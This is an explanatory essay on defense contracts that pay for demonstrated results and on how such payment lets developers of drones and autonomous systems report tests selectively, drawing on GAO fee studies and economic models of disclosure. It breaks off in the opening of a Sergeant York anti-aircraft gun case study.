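# Defense contracts that pay for results, and what developers report about how their autonomous systems behave

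## How defense contracts pay for demonstrated performance, and who runs the tests

In an outcome-contingent contract, payment or a later order depends on a result the seller has to demonstrate. Defense ministries have bought aircraft, missiles and ships this way for decades. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) now applies the same idea to drones, to the software that steers them without a pilot, and to general-purpose AI models. These contracts appeal to buyers because weapons often fall short of what their makers promised, and paying only on success moves part of that risk to the seller.

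When a contract pays for success, someone has to establish that the success happened. An autonomous system chooses some of its actions without an operator's command, and much of what anyone knows about its behavior comes from the developer's simulation runs, onboard logs, and engineers' explanations of why the vehicle acted as it did. A developer whose income depends on that evidence has a reason to slant it. The record can be misleading even without fraud. A developer can report selectively, giving true results but leaving out the less favorable ones. Developer and tester can honestly disagree about whether a run was a failure. The buyer's own officials sometimes prefer not to hear bad news, because their program needs good news too.

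How much room there is for this depends on the contract's payment terms and on who runs the test.

### Ways to tie money to a result

Payment under some contracts hardly depends on results. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the developer's allowable costs, and usually some profit, even if the product performs poorly. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed sum for goods it has accepted. The other forms of contract tie part of the payment to something more specific.

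The simplest arrangement is a milestone payment, a fixed sum that the buyer releases once it accepts an agreed event or result as complete. The event might be a drone's first flight without a pilot at the controls, or ten such flights in a row, but it might also be a design review or the delivery of a document. When the developer claims the milestone, an official on the buyer's side approves or rejects the claim, usually on the advice of the program office, the military office that manages the purchase and is responsible for its cost and schedule.

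The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing, formally provides for paying for demonstrated performance through performance-based payments. These are a kind of financing in which the government advances part of the price of goods it has not yet received, up to a long-standing cap of 90 percent, as the contractor reaches defined events or measurable levels of performance. The contractor signs a certificate that its payment request is true and correct. The contracting officer, the official with legal power to bind the government, then decides whether the contractor has met the criterion.

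An incentive fee moves by formula. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a study by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, describes the mechanics. The contract names a target cost and a target fee, and the fee shrinks or grows by an agreed share of every dollar above or below the target cost. Suppose the target cost is $100 million, the target fee $8 million and the contractor's share 30 percent. A contractor that spends $110 million then earns 8 − 0.3 × (110 − 100) = $5 million. The same device can reward missile range or aircraft speed. The contracting officer applies the formula, and there is little to argue about once everyone agrees on the inputs. (For cost, the inputs are accounts that an auditor can check. For missile range they are test data.)

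An award fee depends on the buyer's judgment and suits qualities that a formula cannot measure, such as technical ingenuity or good management. Program officials brief an evaluation board on the contractor's performance, typically twice a year. The contractor may submit a self-assessment and brief the board in person. The board recommends an amount to a fee-determining official, usually from outside the program, who makes the decision. The contractor can appeal the decision to that same official.

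A production option can reward good performance later, with a larger sale. The U.S. Code section *Contract authority for development and demonstration of initial or additional prototype units* lets the Pentagon include an option for initial production in certain contracts for developing new technology. The contracting officer decides whether to use the option, and a good test result does not oblige the government to do so.

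Prizes are the clearest case of paying for demonstrated performance. The U.S. Code (2021) provides standing authority for them in section 4025, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made them famous with its contests for self-driving vehicles. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest finish on a course through the Mojave Desert, but no vehicle finished, so DARPA kept the money. In October 2005 a car from Stanford University won $2 million. DARPA wrote the rules, laid out the course and timed the cars, so the decision did not depend on any team's own account of its performance.

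### Prototype agreements and the order that may follow

Drone and AI companies that are new to the Pentagon often start with a prototype agreement, formally called an "other transaction." This is a contract for building and trying a prototype outside ordinary procurement rules, such as the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with the AI company Anthropic. These agreements are quick and flexible, but Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explains that the ordinary rules' default clauses and dispute procedures don't apply, so each side has only the protections it negotiated. The two sides can also negotiate what counts as a successful prototype.

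The governing statute is section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. Its definition of a prototype includes new uses of commercial technology, business processes, and a "demonstration of operational utility", so a language model on trial in a headquarters qualifies, as does a new boat. To use the authority, the Pentagon generally has to involve small businesses or companies from outside the traditional defense industry, or have other parties pay at least a third of the cost. A senior official can also approve an agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

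The larger sums are usually in follow-on production, an order that the Pentagon may place without new competition. By statute, the Pentagon must have chosen the participants in the prototype project competitively, and they must have "successfully completed" it. The Pentagon itself determines whether they have. Congress defined six terms in that section of the statute, including "small business" and "prototype project", but did not define successful completion. The 2018 edition of the Pentagon's guide to other transactions allowed an official to find success if the project had met its key technical goals, satisfied the metrics in the agreement, or produced a particularly favorable or unexpected result that justified production. A prototype that missed its goals but did something else well could qualify under the last of these.

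For follow-on orders above $100 million, a senior official must also notify Congress and confirm in writing that the project met the statute's conditions and that using the authority is essential to critical national security objectives. These requirements check the decision to buy but add no new evidence about the machine. Congress does require such evidence in a neighboring provision, section 4424. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a commercial digest of the code, that section lets a military service move a prototype into production without the usual competition only if the team has finished the project and shown that the prototype works in a relevant setting. The special funding for that route is small, at most $50 million and only once per system.

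Section 4022 requires agreements worth more than $5 million to let the head of GAO examine the participants' records for up to three years after the final payment. Companies are exempt if they have had no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, which is true of many start-ups. Congress can also ask a company what happened, though this has become harder. *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that a White House order of November 2026 makes contractors disclose congressional requests to the administration and withhold whatever it deems privileged, or risk losing their contracts.

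### Four tests of one boat

A hypothetical small uncrewed boat is meant to patrol a harbor, keep clear of other traffic and tell fishing vessels from possible attackers without a remote pilot. It would go through roughly the same sequence of tests as a conventional American program.

The company first tests the boat in simulation, then on the water. It designs and runs these tests, keeps the data and writes any reports. It must give the Pentagon whatever information the contract requires, but otherwise it does not have to tell outsiders about the tests, including how many runs failed before the one in its sales video.

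The developmental test comes next, during design, to find faults and check the boat against its specification. The program office owns the test plan and often brings in a government range or laboratory, but company engineers typically draft many of the procedures, staff the consoles and repair the boat between runs. Both sides hold data, but even where the government has a full copy, the logs needed to work out why the boat mistook a trawler for an attacker may be readable only with the company's own software. The program office, or a laboratory working for it, writes the official report, and the company writes its own.

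This closeness is reasonable, because the people who built the boat are the ones who can fix it. A developmental test that finds many failures has done its job, but tying a milestone payment to the test works against that purpose. If the same run is meant to find faults and also to release a million dollars, the engineers have a reason to hope it finds none.

An acceptance test is the buyer's check before taking delivery and paying. The contract sets the requirements, and often the company drafts the detailed procedure and the government approves it. Company staff usually operate the boat and compile the test record while a government inspector watches, compares the readings with the required values and signs. The signature matters legally because, under the government's standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is final except for latent defects, fraud, or gross mistakes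 that amount to fraud. The test is narrow, so a boat that reaches its required speed, holds its course and stops on command can pass and still be useless in a crowded harbor at night.

The operational test is meant to settle that. Ordinary sailors take the boat into conditions as close to real use as the testers can arrange. Each service has a test agency, separate from the program office, that designs and runs the test, holds the data and writes the report. The Navy's is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force. Federal law bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of a major program, except in jobs they would also do in combat. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees testing of the larger programs and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

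The order of the tests matters for the money. By the time the sailors get the boat, the company has collected its milestone payments, and the government has accepted the test boats and quite possibly a first production batch. What still hangs on the operational test is the next order. The developer has most influence over the tests that bring in cash soonest, and the independent testers arrive last. A prototype agreement can cut the sequence shorter still, because section 4022 makes successful completion a condition of follow-on production and does not mention an operational test. (Other laws may still require one, if the program is large enough.)

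### Fees that came anyway

For a long time, the Pentagon was lenient in awarding performance-based fees. In 2005 GAO examined award and incentive fees in a random sample of 93 contracts, drawn from 597 that were active between 1999 and 2003. On the median award-fee contract, the Pentagon had paid 90 percent of the available fee. GAO also reviewed 572 evaluation periods and estimated that contractors received no fee in only 1 percent of periods. On about half of the award-fee contracts, officials moved unearned fees into a later period and gave contractors another chance to earn them, a practice known as rollover. GAO estimated that these fees totaled $669 million.

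The Pentagon paid an estimated $8 billion in award fees on these contracts, "regardless of outcomes", according to GAO. Some of that money went to contractors whose programs did well, and the estimate could be off by as much as a quarter. GAO objected that the fees hardly varied with the outcome. The table shows this for four large development programs, and its last column counts rolled-over fee as still available to the contractor.

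| Program | Rise in research and development cost | Delay | Share of available award fee paid to the main contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | $3.7 billion (41%) | 33 months | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | $10.2 billion (47%) | 27 months | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | $10.1 billion (30%) | 11 months | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High satellites | $3.7 billion (99.5%) | more than 12 months | 74% |

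This is partly explained by what the boards were judging. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, $28 million, depended on management, which covered how responsive the contractor was, how accurate its proposals were, and whether its data arrived on time. A company could score well on these criteria even if the ship was running late. Earlier research that GAO reviewed also found that many board members started from the full fee and looked for reasons to deduct, instead of starting from zero.

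Two missile-defense programs went the other way. The Airborne Laser was an aircraft with a laser for shooting down missiles, and its contractor had collected 95 percent of the available award fee through a run of overruns and delays. In June 2002 the Pentagon rewrote the fee plan around a successful demonstration of the system by December 2004. The demonstration did not happen, and the contractor received none of the $73.6 million at stake. For the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense system, a ground-based interceptor, the Pentagon set aside a special pool of $50 million for flight tests. Success in one of the first two flights would bring the contractor $25 million, and a miss would cost it a $15 million credit to the government. On a single flight the difference between hitting and missing could come to $40 million. (The contract still had an ordinary, subjective award fee worth more than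 ten times the special pool.)

Contracting and program officials thought these fees improved contractors' performance on an estimated 77 percent of the contracts, but the Pentagon had collected no data that could show it. Studies going back to the 1960s had found that incentive fees did little to control cost, partly because companies care about more than the profit on their current contract. Winning future contracts can matter more. If that is right, the prospect of a production order motivates a company much more than a fee of a few percent, and today's prototype agreements are a more serious test of contingent pay than the award fees were.

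The study led Congress to cut almost $65 million from one year's budget for the Joint Strike Fighter because the program office had rolled over fees, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*.

### The push of 2026

Executive Order 14372 of January 7, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026), targets shareholder payouts and executive pay rather than contract fees. The Secretary is to identify contractors for critical weapons and supplies that underperform, invest too little or produce too slowly while buying back stock or paying dividends. A contractor on the list may get 15 days to offer a remediation plan. Future contracts are to forbid buybacks and dividends during underperformance and to link executives' incentive pay to on-time delivery and increased production.

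The order leaves the Secretary to judge underperformance, with no formula or outside certifier. Its preamble refers to "a superior product", but the pay terms reward speed and volume and don't mention test results. An executive under such terms gains when a boat ships on schedule and could lose part of the bonus if a tester finds a fault in the last month.

Senators Mike Lee and Elizabeth Warren, who sponsor a bill on contractor payouts, consider the executive order a success. The Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Warren Urge Pentagon to Codify Trump's Successful EO* (2026) reports that buybacks and dividends at four of the largest contractors fell to $2.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, from $4.2 billion a year earlier. These figures don't measure whether weapons work. The Senate Armed Services Committee put the approach of the senators' bill into its defense authorization bill, but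 that approach would loosen the tie between payouts and performance. Mayer Brown's *Senate NDAA Would Impose Sweeping New Restrictions on Stock Buybacks and Dividends* (2026) explains that it would restrict payouts by every Pentagon contractor regardless of performance, with waivers for those that have approved investment plans. In July 2026 the House version had no similar provision.

A second White House order, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (April 30, 2026), makes fixed-price contracts, or ones that tie profit to performance metrics, the default across the government. Pentagon officials who want another type must justify it in writing, and for contracts above $100 million they also need the agency head's approval. Research and pre-production development are exempt from that approval, which is sensible because nobody can quote an honest fixed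 price for something that does not exist yet. The exemption also means the order puts the least pressure on the stage most autonomous systems are in now.

The furthest step so far came in September 2026, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed a prototype agreement with Red Cell Partners, a firm that founds and funds technology companies. The agreement is worth up to $100 million in the first year. Red Cell covers the upfront costs, and its companies earn money only from the costs they eliminate for the department, according to *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* (Vincent, 2026). In the firm's hypothetical example, an AI "audit agent" lets the Air Force cancel expensive consulting contracts, and the company that built the agent keeps a percentage of the savings. Red Cell's *Defense Contracting Is Broken. We Want to Fix It* compares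 this with its founder's earlier health business, which tied rewards to patients' outcomes. Red Cell's *Shared Savings* argues that the model aligns the vendor's incentives with the government's.

Paying a vendor a share of the savings ties payment to results up to a point. A vendor that saves nothing should get nothing, and the taxpayer risks little upfront. The payment is s × (B − A), where s is the vendor's share, B is what the Pentagon would have spent without the AI tool, and A is what it spends after the tool arrives. Accountants can look up A, but nobody can observe what the Pentagon would have spent otherwise. The Pentagon has been cancelling consulting contracts for its own reasons since early 2025, so it might have cancelled some of the contracts an audit agent flags anyway. Red Cell's spokesperson told Vincent that the companies get paid "if they can prove they saved the department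 money", and a department official spoke of a portion of the "recognized savings". Vincent's article does not name anyone responsible for deciding which savings count.

### A result, or a report of a result

The Red Cell agreement and the missile-defense flights both tie payment to outcomes, but they pay for very different things. When an interceptor flies at a target on a government range, the range's own radars and cameras show whether it hit, so the $25 million depends on the hit regardless of what the contractor reports. If payment instead depends on a document, such as a certificate, a self-assessment or a calculation of savings, and the buyer has no separate way of learning what happened, the buyer is paying for a report of a result and will pay as much for a wrong report as for a right one, at least until somebody checks.

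Most contracts lie somewhere between these, and those for autonomous systems tend to be closer to paying for a report. A hit is a single event that a camera can record. "Identifies vessels correctly 95 percent of the time" is a statistic, so before anyone can pay for it, someone has to write down which encounters count, what each vessel really was, and whether to exclude periods of fog. Suppose the harbor boat's milestone reads "identify 95 percent of vessels correctly in a trial run and scored by the government". To be paid, the company has to improve the boat or persuade the government's scorers. If the milestone instead reads "deliver a test report showing 95 percent correct identification", the price and the percentage are the same, but the company decides when to test and which results to count.

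## How payment for results can change what a developer reports

A developer that decides when to test and which results to count can get a weak product past a test without reporting anything false. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with drug companies, teachers and corporate managers in mind, and they don't all conclude that the buyer loses. Paying for one result also changes what the engineers work on, so problems can start before the first test.

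### Effort moves to what the buyer measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only signals of that effort, and some tasks give no signal. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate times the measured result. If the employer raises the bonus rate, the worker does more of the measured task, partly by doing less of everything else.

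Their first illustration is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the exam and neglect curiosity and writing. One South Carolina teacher went further in 1989 and gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test. Similarly, a developer paid for the harbor boat's vessel identification rate could neglect whether the boat behaves sensibly in a crowded channel at night, which that rate doesn't measure.

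With one measured task and one that nobody can measure, the employer's best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and on the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly extra effort on each task gets harder for the worker, and C₁₂ describes how much harder one task gets when the worker puts more effort into the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. Suppose the measurement is perfect, so σ² is zero and the denominator is 1. If B₁ is 4, B₂ is 6 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is ½, the best bonus rate is 4 − 6 × ½ = 1. If the two tasks did not compete for effort, it would be 4. So even a flawless test may justify only a weak incentive when the buyer also wants something the test doesn't cover.

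In the extreme case, it is best to pay no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and for whom a careless job is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time, so the homeowner does better to pay a flat price and ask for care. This result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus, which is plausible for a builder but less so for a start-up whose investors expect a return. Still, it offers a possible defense of the flat award fees that GAO criticized in 2005. If a board can't measure what matters most, paying nearly every contractor nearly the full fee may do less harm than paying for the part it can measure.

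Another remedy in the paper is to split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person on strong incentives and the rest to another on weak ones. By that logic, a buyer could pay the developer for each hit and pay a separate tester a flat fee to look for faults. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for effort spent on influencing the measurement itself, as when a manager manipulates the accounts. A weapon's developer would do this by shaping the test.

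### Getting a 70 percent drone over an 80 percent bar

Suppose an interceptor drone hits its target 70 percent of the time, and a contract releases $1 million if it hits on at least 8 of 10 shots. If the shots are independent, the chances of exactly 8, 9 and 10 hits are 0.233, 0.121 and 0.028, which add up to 0.38. A drone that isn't good enough therefore passes by luck more than a third of the time. The table shows how that chance grows as the developer gains some freedom over the test, even though the drone is the same in every row and every reported hit really happened.

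| What the developer may do | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one series of ten, and every shot counts | 0.38 |
| Keep firing after the tenth shot and stop once the tally reaches 80 percent | 0.49 |
| Have up to two misses excused | 0.65 |
| Run three series and report the best | 0.76 |
| Fire only in calm weather | 0.82 |
| Run three series, with up to two misses excused in each | 0.96 |

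The weather row assumes that the drone hits 85 percent of the time in calm air and 55 percent in wind, and that the two conditions are equally common. A developer that tests only on calm days can therefore show an 85 percent hit rate. It can do this without leaving anything out of its report, and a buyer who doesn't ask about the wind won't notice. Something similar happens in research. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) cites a review of 111 trials of an American energy-saving program, covering more than 8 million people. The sponsoring company and its partner utilities tended to start at the sites where the program worked best, and the measured effect shrank at later sites.

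A developer can repeat the series until one passes. One series fails with probability 0.617, so three in a row fail with probability 0.617³, or about 0.235, and the developer gets at least one pass in three series about 76.5 percent of the time. On average, it needs 2.6 series to get a pass. On a test range, the developer has to pay for targets, crews and safety officers, which limits the practice somewhat. Simulated series cost almost nothing, and a developer can run hundreds in a morning.

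A no-test ruling leaves a trial out of the score because the scorers blame something other than the weapon, such as a target that never took off or a range radar that lost track of it. Many of these rulings are correct, but people look for excuses after a miss and seldom after a hit. If a contract requires hits on 80 percent of scored shots, rather than eight hits outright, a drone that hits seven times in ten fails. If the scorers excuse two of the three misses, the score becomes seven in eight, or 87.5 percent, and the drone passes. Over a long campaign, a developer that can explain away half its misses raises a 70 percent drone's score to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.15) = 82 percent. If the scorers examined the hits equally hard and threw out half of those as well, the score would return to 70 percent.

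Stopping a test when the results look good is the weakest of these tricks, because every shot stays in the record. Even with unlimited ammunition, a developer has only a 0.49 chance of reaching 80 percent, since the success rate may never recover from a bad start.

A bigger test makes it harder to pass by luck, but it doesn't correct for easy weather or one-sided excuses, because a larger sample reduces random error and not bias. If a test has 100 shots and requires 80 hits to pass, a drone that hits 70 percent of the time passes a single series about 2 percent of the time, and the best of three about 5 percent. If the developer can choose calm days for all 100 shots, or get up to 20 misses excused, the same drone passes more than nine times in ten, which is more often than in the short test.

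### What a buyer can infer from silence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument suggesting that none of this should matter much, because a sensible buyer will assume the worst about whatever the developer doesn't show. Suppose the buyer knows that the developer ran only one series of ten and regards every score from 0 to 10 as equally likely. The developer can show the score or withhold it, but cannot fake it.

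If every developer kept quiet, the buyer would assume an average score of 5. A developer with 6 or more would therefore disclose its score. The buyer would then take silence to mean a score from 0 to 5, or 2.5 on average, so developers with 3, 4 or 5 would also want to disclose. The remaining scores, 0 to 2, average 1, which gives a developer with a 2 reason to disclose. Eventually only a developer with no hits has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the buyer learns every score without a disclosure rule or an inspector.

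The argument depends on the buyer knowing that the series took place. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their firm's share price but not its earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager has any news. Similarly, if the buyer thinks there is an even chance that nobody ran the series, it treats silence as a score of about 4.1 hits, and developers who scored 4 or less stay silent. If the buyer is 90 percent sure that the series took place, it treats silence as a score of about 2.2 hits, and only developers who scored 2 or less stay silent. The pattern also holds in later models. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), managers reveal only sufficiently favorable news.

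Developers of autonomous systems are mostly in the situation Dye describes. An outsider could find a record of a test range booking, but not of a simulation run on the company's own servers. And a company that reports only its best series of tests has still reported something, so the buyer sees no missing report to be suspicious about.

### What chosen evidence is worth

A buyer who knows that the developer picked the result can still learn from it. Suppose the drone is equally likely to be a 70 percent drone or a 90 percent one, and that the weaker drone passes a single series with probability 0.38 and the better one with probability 0.93. If the developer ran one series, a pass raises the buyer's confidence in having the better drone from 50 percent to 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.38), or 71 percent. If the developer ran three and showed the best, a pass raises it only to 57 percent, because most weak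 drones would have passed too. But failure is much stronger evidence of a weak drone when the developer ran three series. The chance that the drone is the better one falls to 10 percent after a single failed series, and to about 0.15 percent if the best of three fails.

Selection therefore makes a good result weaker evidence and a bad result stronger evidence. Which effect matters depends on the buyer. In their 2017 paper, Di Tillio and colleagues study trials with a few possible outcomes, and their model is the closest of these to a hit-or-miss test. They find that picking a favorable site, or running two trials and reporting the better one, hurts a demanding evaluator, who needs strong evidence to approve. Picking the site helps a lenient evaluator, who rejects only when the evidence is very bad.

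Selective reporting can leave both sides worse off. In one version of the model, a researcher secretly runs the same trial in Milan and Copenhagen and reports the better result. With even odds throughout, a top result from a single honest trial leads the evaluator to expect an average benefit of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same result supports an expectation of only 0.71 if it is the better of two. If the evaluator's threshold for approval lies between those figures, it approves after a top result from an honest trial but never after a selected one. The researcher would then gain from a rule that made cheating impossible, and an honest developer facing a skeptical ministry may be in the same position.

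When a test produces a continuous score, such as how closely an interceptor approaches its target, the buyer can learn more from the best of several scores than from a single random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that this depends on how the noise in the scores is distributed. If the noise follows a normal bell curve, the best of three scores has about 75 percent of the spread of a single score, and the best of ten has about 59 percent. The buyer can subtract the average boost from selection and get a more precise measurement than one random trial would give. If the noise is exponential, with a long tail of lucky results, the best of three has 117 percent of the spread of a single score, and the buyer learns less. When the developer reports only one result, the effect of selection depends on the curve of log(−log F(x)), where F(x) is the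 probability that the noise falls below x. More selection helps the buyer if the curve bends downward throughout and hurts if it bends upward.

This is less comforting for defense buyers than it sounds. The comparison is with the same number of random results, and an evaluator who could see all the trials would do at least as well as one who sees the best. The evaluator also has to know how many trials the winner came from. When the number is hidden, Di Tillio and colleagues describe a rat race: the developer runs extra trials, the evaluator expects this and discounts the result, and the developer wastes part of the money. In an earlier draft of the paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) add that doubt about the number tends to hurt the evaluator. (They also found a case that runs the other way. An evaluator strongly inclined to reject can gain even from selection it knows nothing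 about, because it wrongly rejects fewer good products, and that can outweigh the extra bad ones it approves.)

All of these results assume an evaluator who discounts correctly, and people may not. A laboratory test of the theory, *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023), gave players in the researcher's role private information about one of two sites and let them choose where to run the trial. An earlier report on the experiment, with the same title, found that the researchers chose much as predicted, while the evaluators departed significantly from the theory. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the trial, although in theory they should sometimes lose. If Pentagon officials resemble these evaluators, their skepticism gives less protection than the theory predicts.

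A developer can benefit from controlling the tests even when the buyer sees every result. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for tests whose results are all public. Neither side knows at the start whether the product is good, and the company wants approval either way. Say the buyer gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 3 from approving a bad one, so that it approves once it is 75 percent confident. The company stops testing and applies as soon as confidence reaches 75 percent. If testing is nearly free and confidence starts at 50 percent, the company gets every good product approved and a third of the bad ones. The buyer's average gain from an approval is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so on average it is no better off than if it had rejected everything without a test.

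A buyer who can send the company back for more tests will insist on more than 75 percent. Fewer bad products get through, but the company, which pays for the tests, gives up sooner on products that start badly, including some good ones. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides do better if the buyer commits in advance to a slightly lower standard than it would otherwise insist on. They liken this to American drug regulation after 1962. When tests are very expensive, letting the company decide when to apply can even be best for the two sides together.

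Much of this still holds if the company keeps its results private, as long as it can prove the ones it shows and the buyer can see how long the testing lasted. The standard in the model is set in advance and applies to all the evidence so far, while a contract that demands eight hits in ten applies to only one series. To get the benefit, the buyer has to know how many series there were. That is much less than full access to the developer's data, and the company would find it harder to refuse by citing trade secrecy.

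### Restraints on the developer, and officials who want a pass

The company in Henry and Ottaviani's model gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. They note that liability or damage to reputation would change that. A warranty is the most direct way to create such liability. Suppose a company earns $1 million for passing a test and must refund it if the drone falls short in service, and the buyer has an even chance of finding out. A company with a weak drone still gains $500,000 on average by passing. The total penalty, including the refund, has to exceed $2 million before the company would rather fail the test. If a weapon sits in a warehouse until a war begins, the chance of finding out may be much lower than one half, and the penalty would have to be higher.

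Reputation works in a similar way, without a contract. A large contractor that expects to sell to the same air force for thirty years has a lot to lose if pilots find that its missiles miss. A start-up with six months of cash has less to lose, because if it fails this test, it may not survive long enough to benefit from a good reputation. The prospect of repeat business can also encourage distorted reporting, because a large follow-on order makes passing the test more valuable. Whether that prospect also makes the company careful depends on whether the buyer learns the drone's real hit rate before or after placing the order.

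Legal risk also restrains developers, although fraud law deters them more readily from inventing results than from truthfully reporting only their best test series. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas model firms that can be sued for failing to disclose bad news. In their model, this risk also leads firms to announce less good news. Marinovic and Varas still conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information out, particularly when the information is commercially sensitive.

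These restraints all depend on the buyer wanting to know the truth, and the program office may not. A failed test means a delay for its officials, awkward questions from Congress and perhaps a smaller budget. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the confidence a buyer needs to approve a product is L / (G + L), where G is the gain from approving a good product and L is the loss from approving a bad one. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, the buyer needs to be 75 percent confident. But soldiers bear most of the loss when a weapon doesn't work, often years after the program's managers have moved on. If the office counts only 0.25 of that loss of 3, the confidence it needs drops to 20 percent. An office that starts out 50 percent confident would then approve the weapon without a test, unless it needed a result to show somebody else.

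In that situation the developer has little to hide from the program office, and the two may agree between themselves on the no-test rulings. They may do this in good faith, since people who have worked on a system for years tend to believe in it and will see a miss with an ambiguous cause as bad luck. An outside scorer may blame the drone for the same miss, and it can be hard to show that either side is wrong.

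### Telling the explanations apart

Worse performance in service than in tests is weak evidence of distortion. Suppose the buyer's drone is equally likely to have a hit rate of 70 percent or 90 percent, and every developer runs exactly one honest test series. The drones that pass will have hit about 90 percent of their targets in the test but will hit about 84 percent in service, because some of them passed by luck. Showing that the contract is to blame requires either a larger drop than this or evidence from the test records.

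Records can help a good deal in telling these practices apart. If a developer repeats series and reports the best, its range bookings and target purchases will exceed what the reported shots required. Scores of 8 will also be suspiciously common compared with scores of 7, which is the most likely score for a 70 percent drone in an honest series. If a developer keeps firing until the tally reaches 80 percent, the series will always end on a hit. If no-test rulings are one-sided, a larger share of misses than of hits will be excused, especially where the scorers knew the outcome before they ruled. If the test conditions were easy, the record will be complete but unlike real use, and the hit rate should hold up on calm days and fall in wind. If engineers neglected what the test didn't cover, a fair and complete test of the measured task will confirm the good score, and the weakness will appear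 in other tasks.

Showing fraud requires a mismatch between the report and the developer's own logs, or proof that someone knew a statement was false. In an honest disagreement, both sides have the same logs but apply different rules to them, ideally rules they wrote down before the test. If a program office didn't want bad news, the best evidence is in its own documents, especially any showing that officials had the poor results when they approved the payment.

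The more optimistic theories can also be tested. If Grossman and Milgrom are right, developers should disclose most of their bad results once buyers know how many trials were run in total, even if buyers have no right to see those results. If reputation restrains developers, the reported record should be closer to the complete one at companies with long order books, at least where buyers find out how weapons perform in service.

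None of this evidence settles whether payment for results causes the differences in reporting. Ministries choose which contracts pay for results, and they may choose those for the systems they trust least. The best way to avoid this problem is to assign payment rules at random and compare the reports, as economists did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, but defense ministries buy too few weapons of any one kind to do this easily. The nearest substitute is a program in which two offices scored the same trials or an outsider later obtained the full record.

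## The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, 1978 to 1985

The Sergeant York was an American anti-aircraft gun that found and tracked its targets by radar. In 1985 the Army and the Pentagon's operational test office, which Congress had created two years earlier, reviewed the same trials of the gun and disagreed about whether it worked. By then GAO and the Defense Department's inspector general had also checked much of what the Army had said about earlier tests.

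The Army wanted the Sergeant York to protect tanks at the front from low-flying jets and attack helicopters. The Army's existing gun, the Vulcan, could not keep up with the newest tanks or drive off modern helicopters. The Sergeant York had a crew of three and carried two 40-millimeter cannons and a radar from the F-16 fighter on an old tank chassis. Its computer was meant to pick aircraft out of the radar picture, classify them, rank them by urgency and aim the cannons, so the crew depended on software to tell helicopters from other moving objects.

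The gun also had to be quick. According to a case study in the Army's journal for military lawyers (Department of the Army, 1988), the specification allowed eight seconds between a helicopter's appearance and the first shot. A shell took another seven seconds to travel four kilometers, which the Army then considered the longest range at which helicopters could usefully attack, so it would arrive 15 seconds after the helicopter appeared.

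### A contract with dates in it

In January 1978 the Army gave Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics fixed-price contracts to build competing prototypes in 29 months. It set 12 firm requirements and let the companies trade off 43 others to save money, and Ford dropped night vision. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), officials met each company for two days every quarter and otherwise relied on the companies' own reports. The Army also restricted who else in government could see this information, to protect trade secrets and make a protest from the loser less likely. For more than two years, hardly anyone outside the companies and a small project office knew how well the guns worked.

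Ford won the competition and in May 1981 received a contract with a ceiling price of $1.725 billion to finish the design, with three options for production guns at prices it had offered while competing. The Army could order 50 guns in May 1982, 96 a year later, and 130 (later cut to 117) a year after that. The contract did not require the gun to pass any tests before the Army used an option. Because each option depended on a calendar date, the Army risked losing a good price if it waited for better evidence.

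Strictly speaking, then, only the original competition was outcome-contingent. But officials still had to justify each order to the Pentagon's leaders and to Congress, and these were the tests they had to go on:

| Test | Decision it was supposed to inform | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot-off, June to November 1980 | Choice between Ford and General Dynamics | Contract with a $1.725 billion ceiling |
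| Check test, November 1981 to January 1982 | First option, May 1982 | 50 guns, target price $350.1 million |
| Reliability tests run by Ford and the project manager, 1982 | Second option, May 1983 | 96 guns, target price $438.5 million |
| Limited test, summer 1984 | Third option, originally due May 1984 | 117 guns |
| Production and operational tests, December 1984 to June 1985 | Third option and everything after it | About $3 billion |

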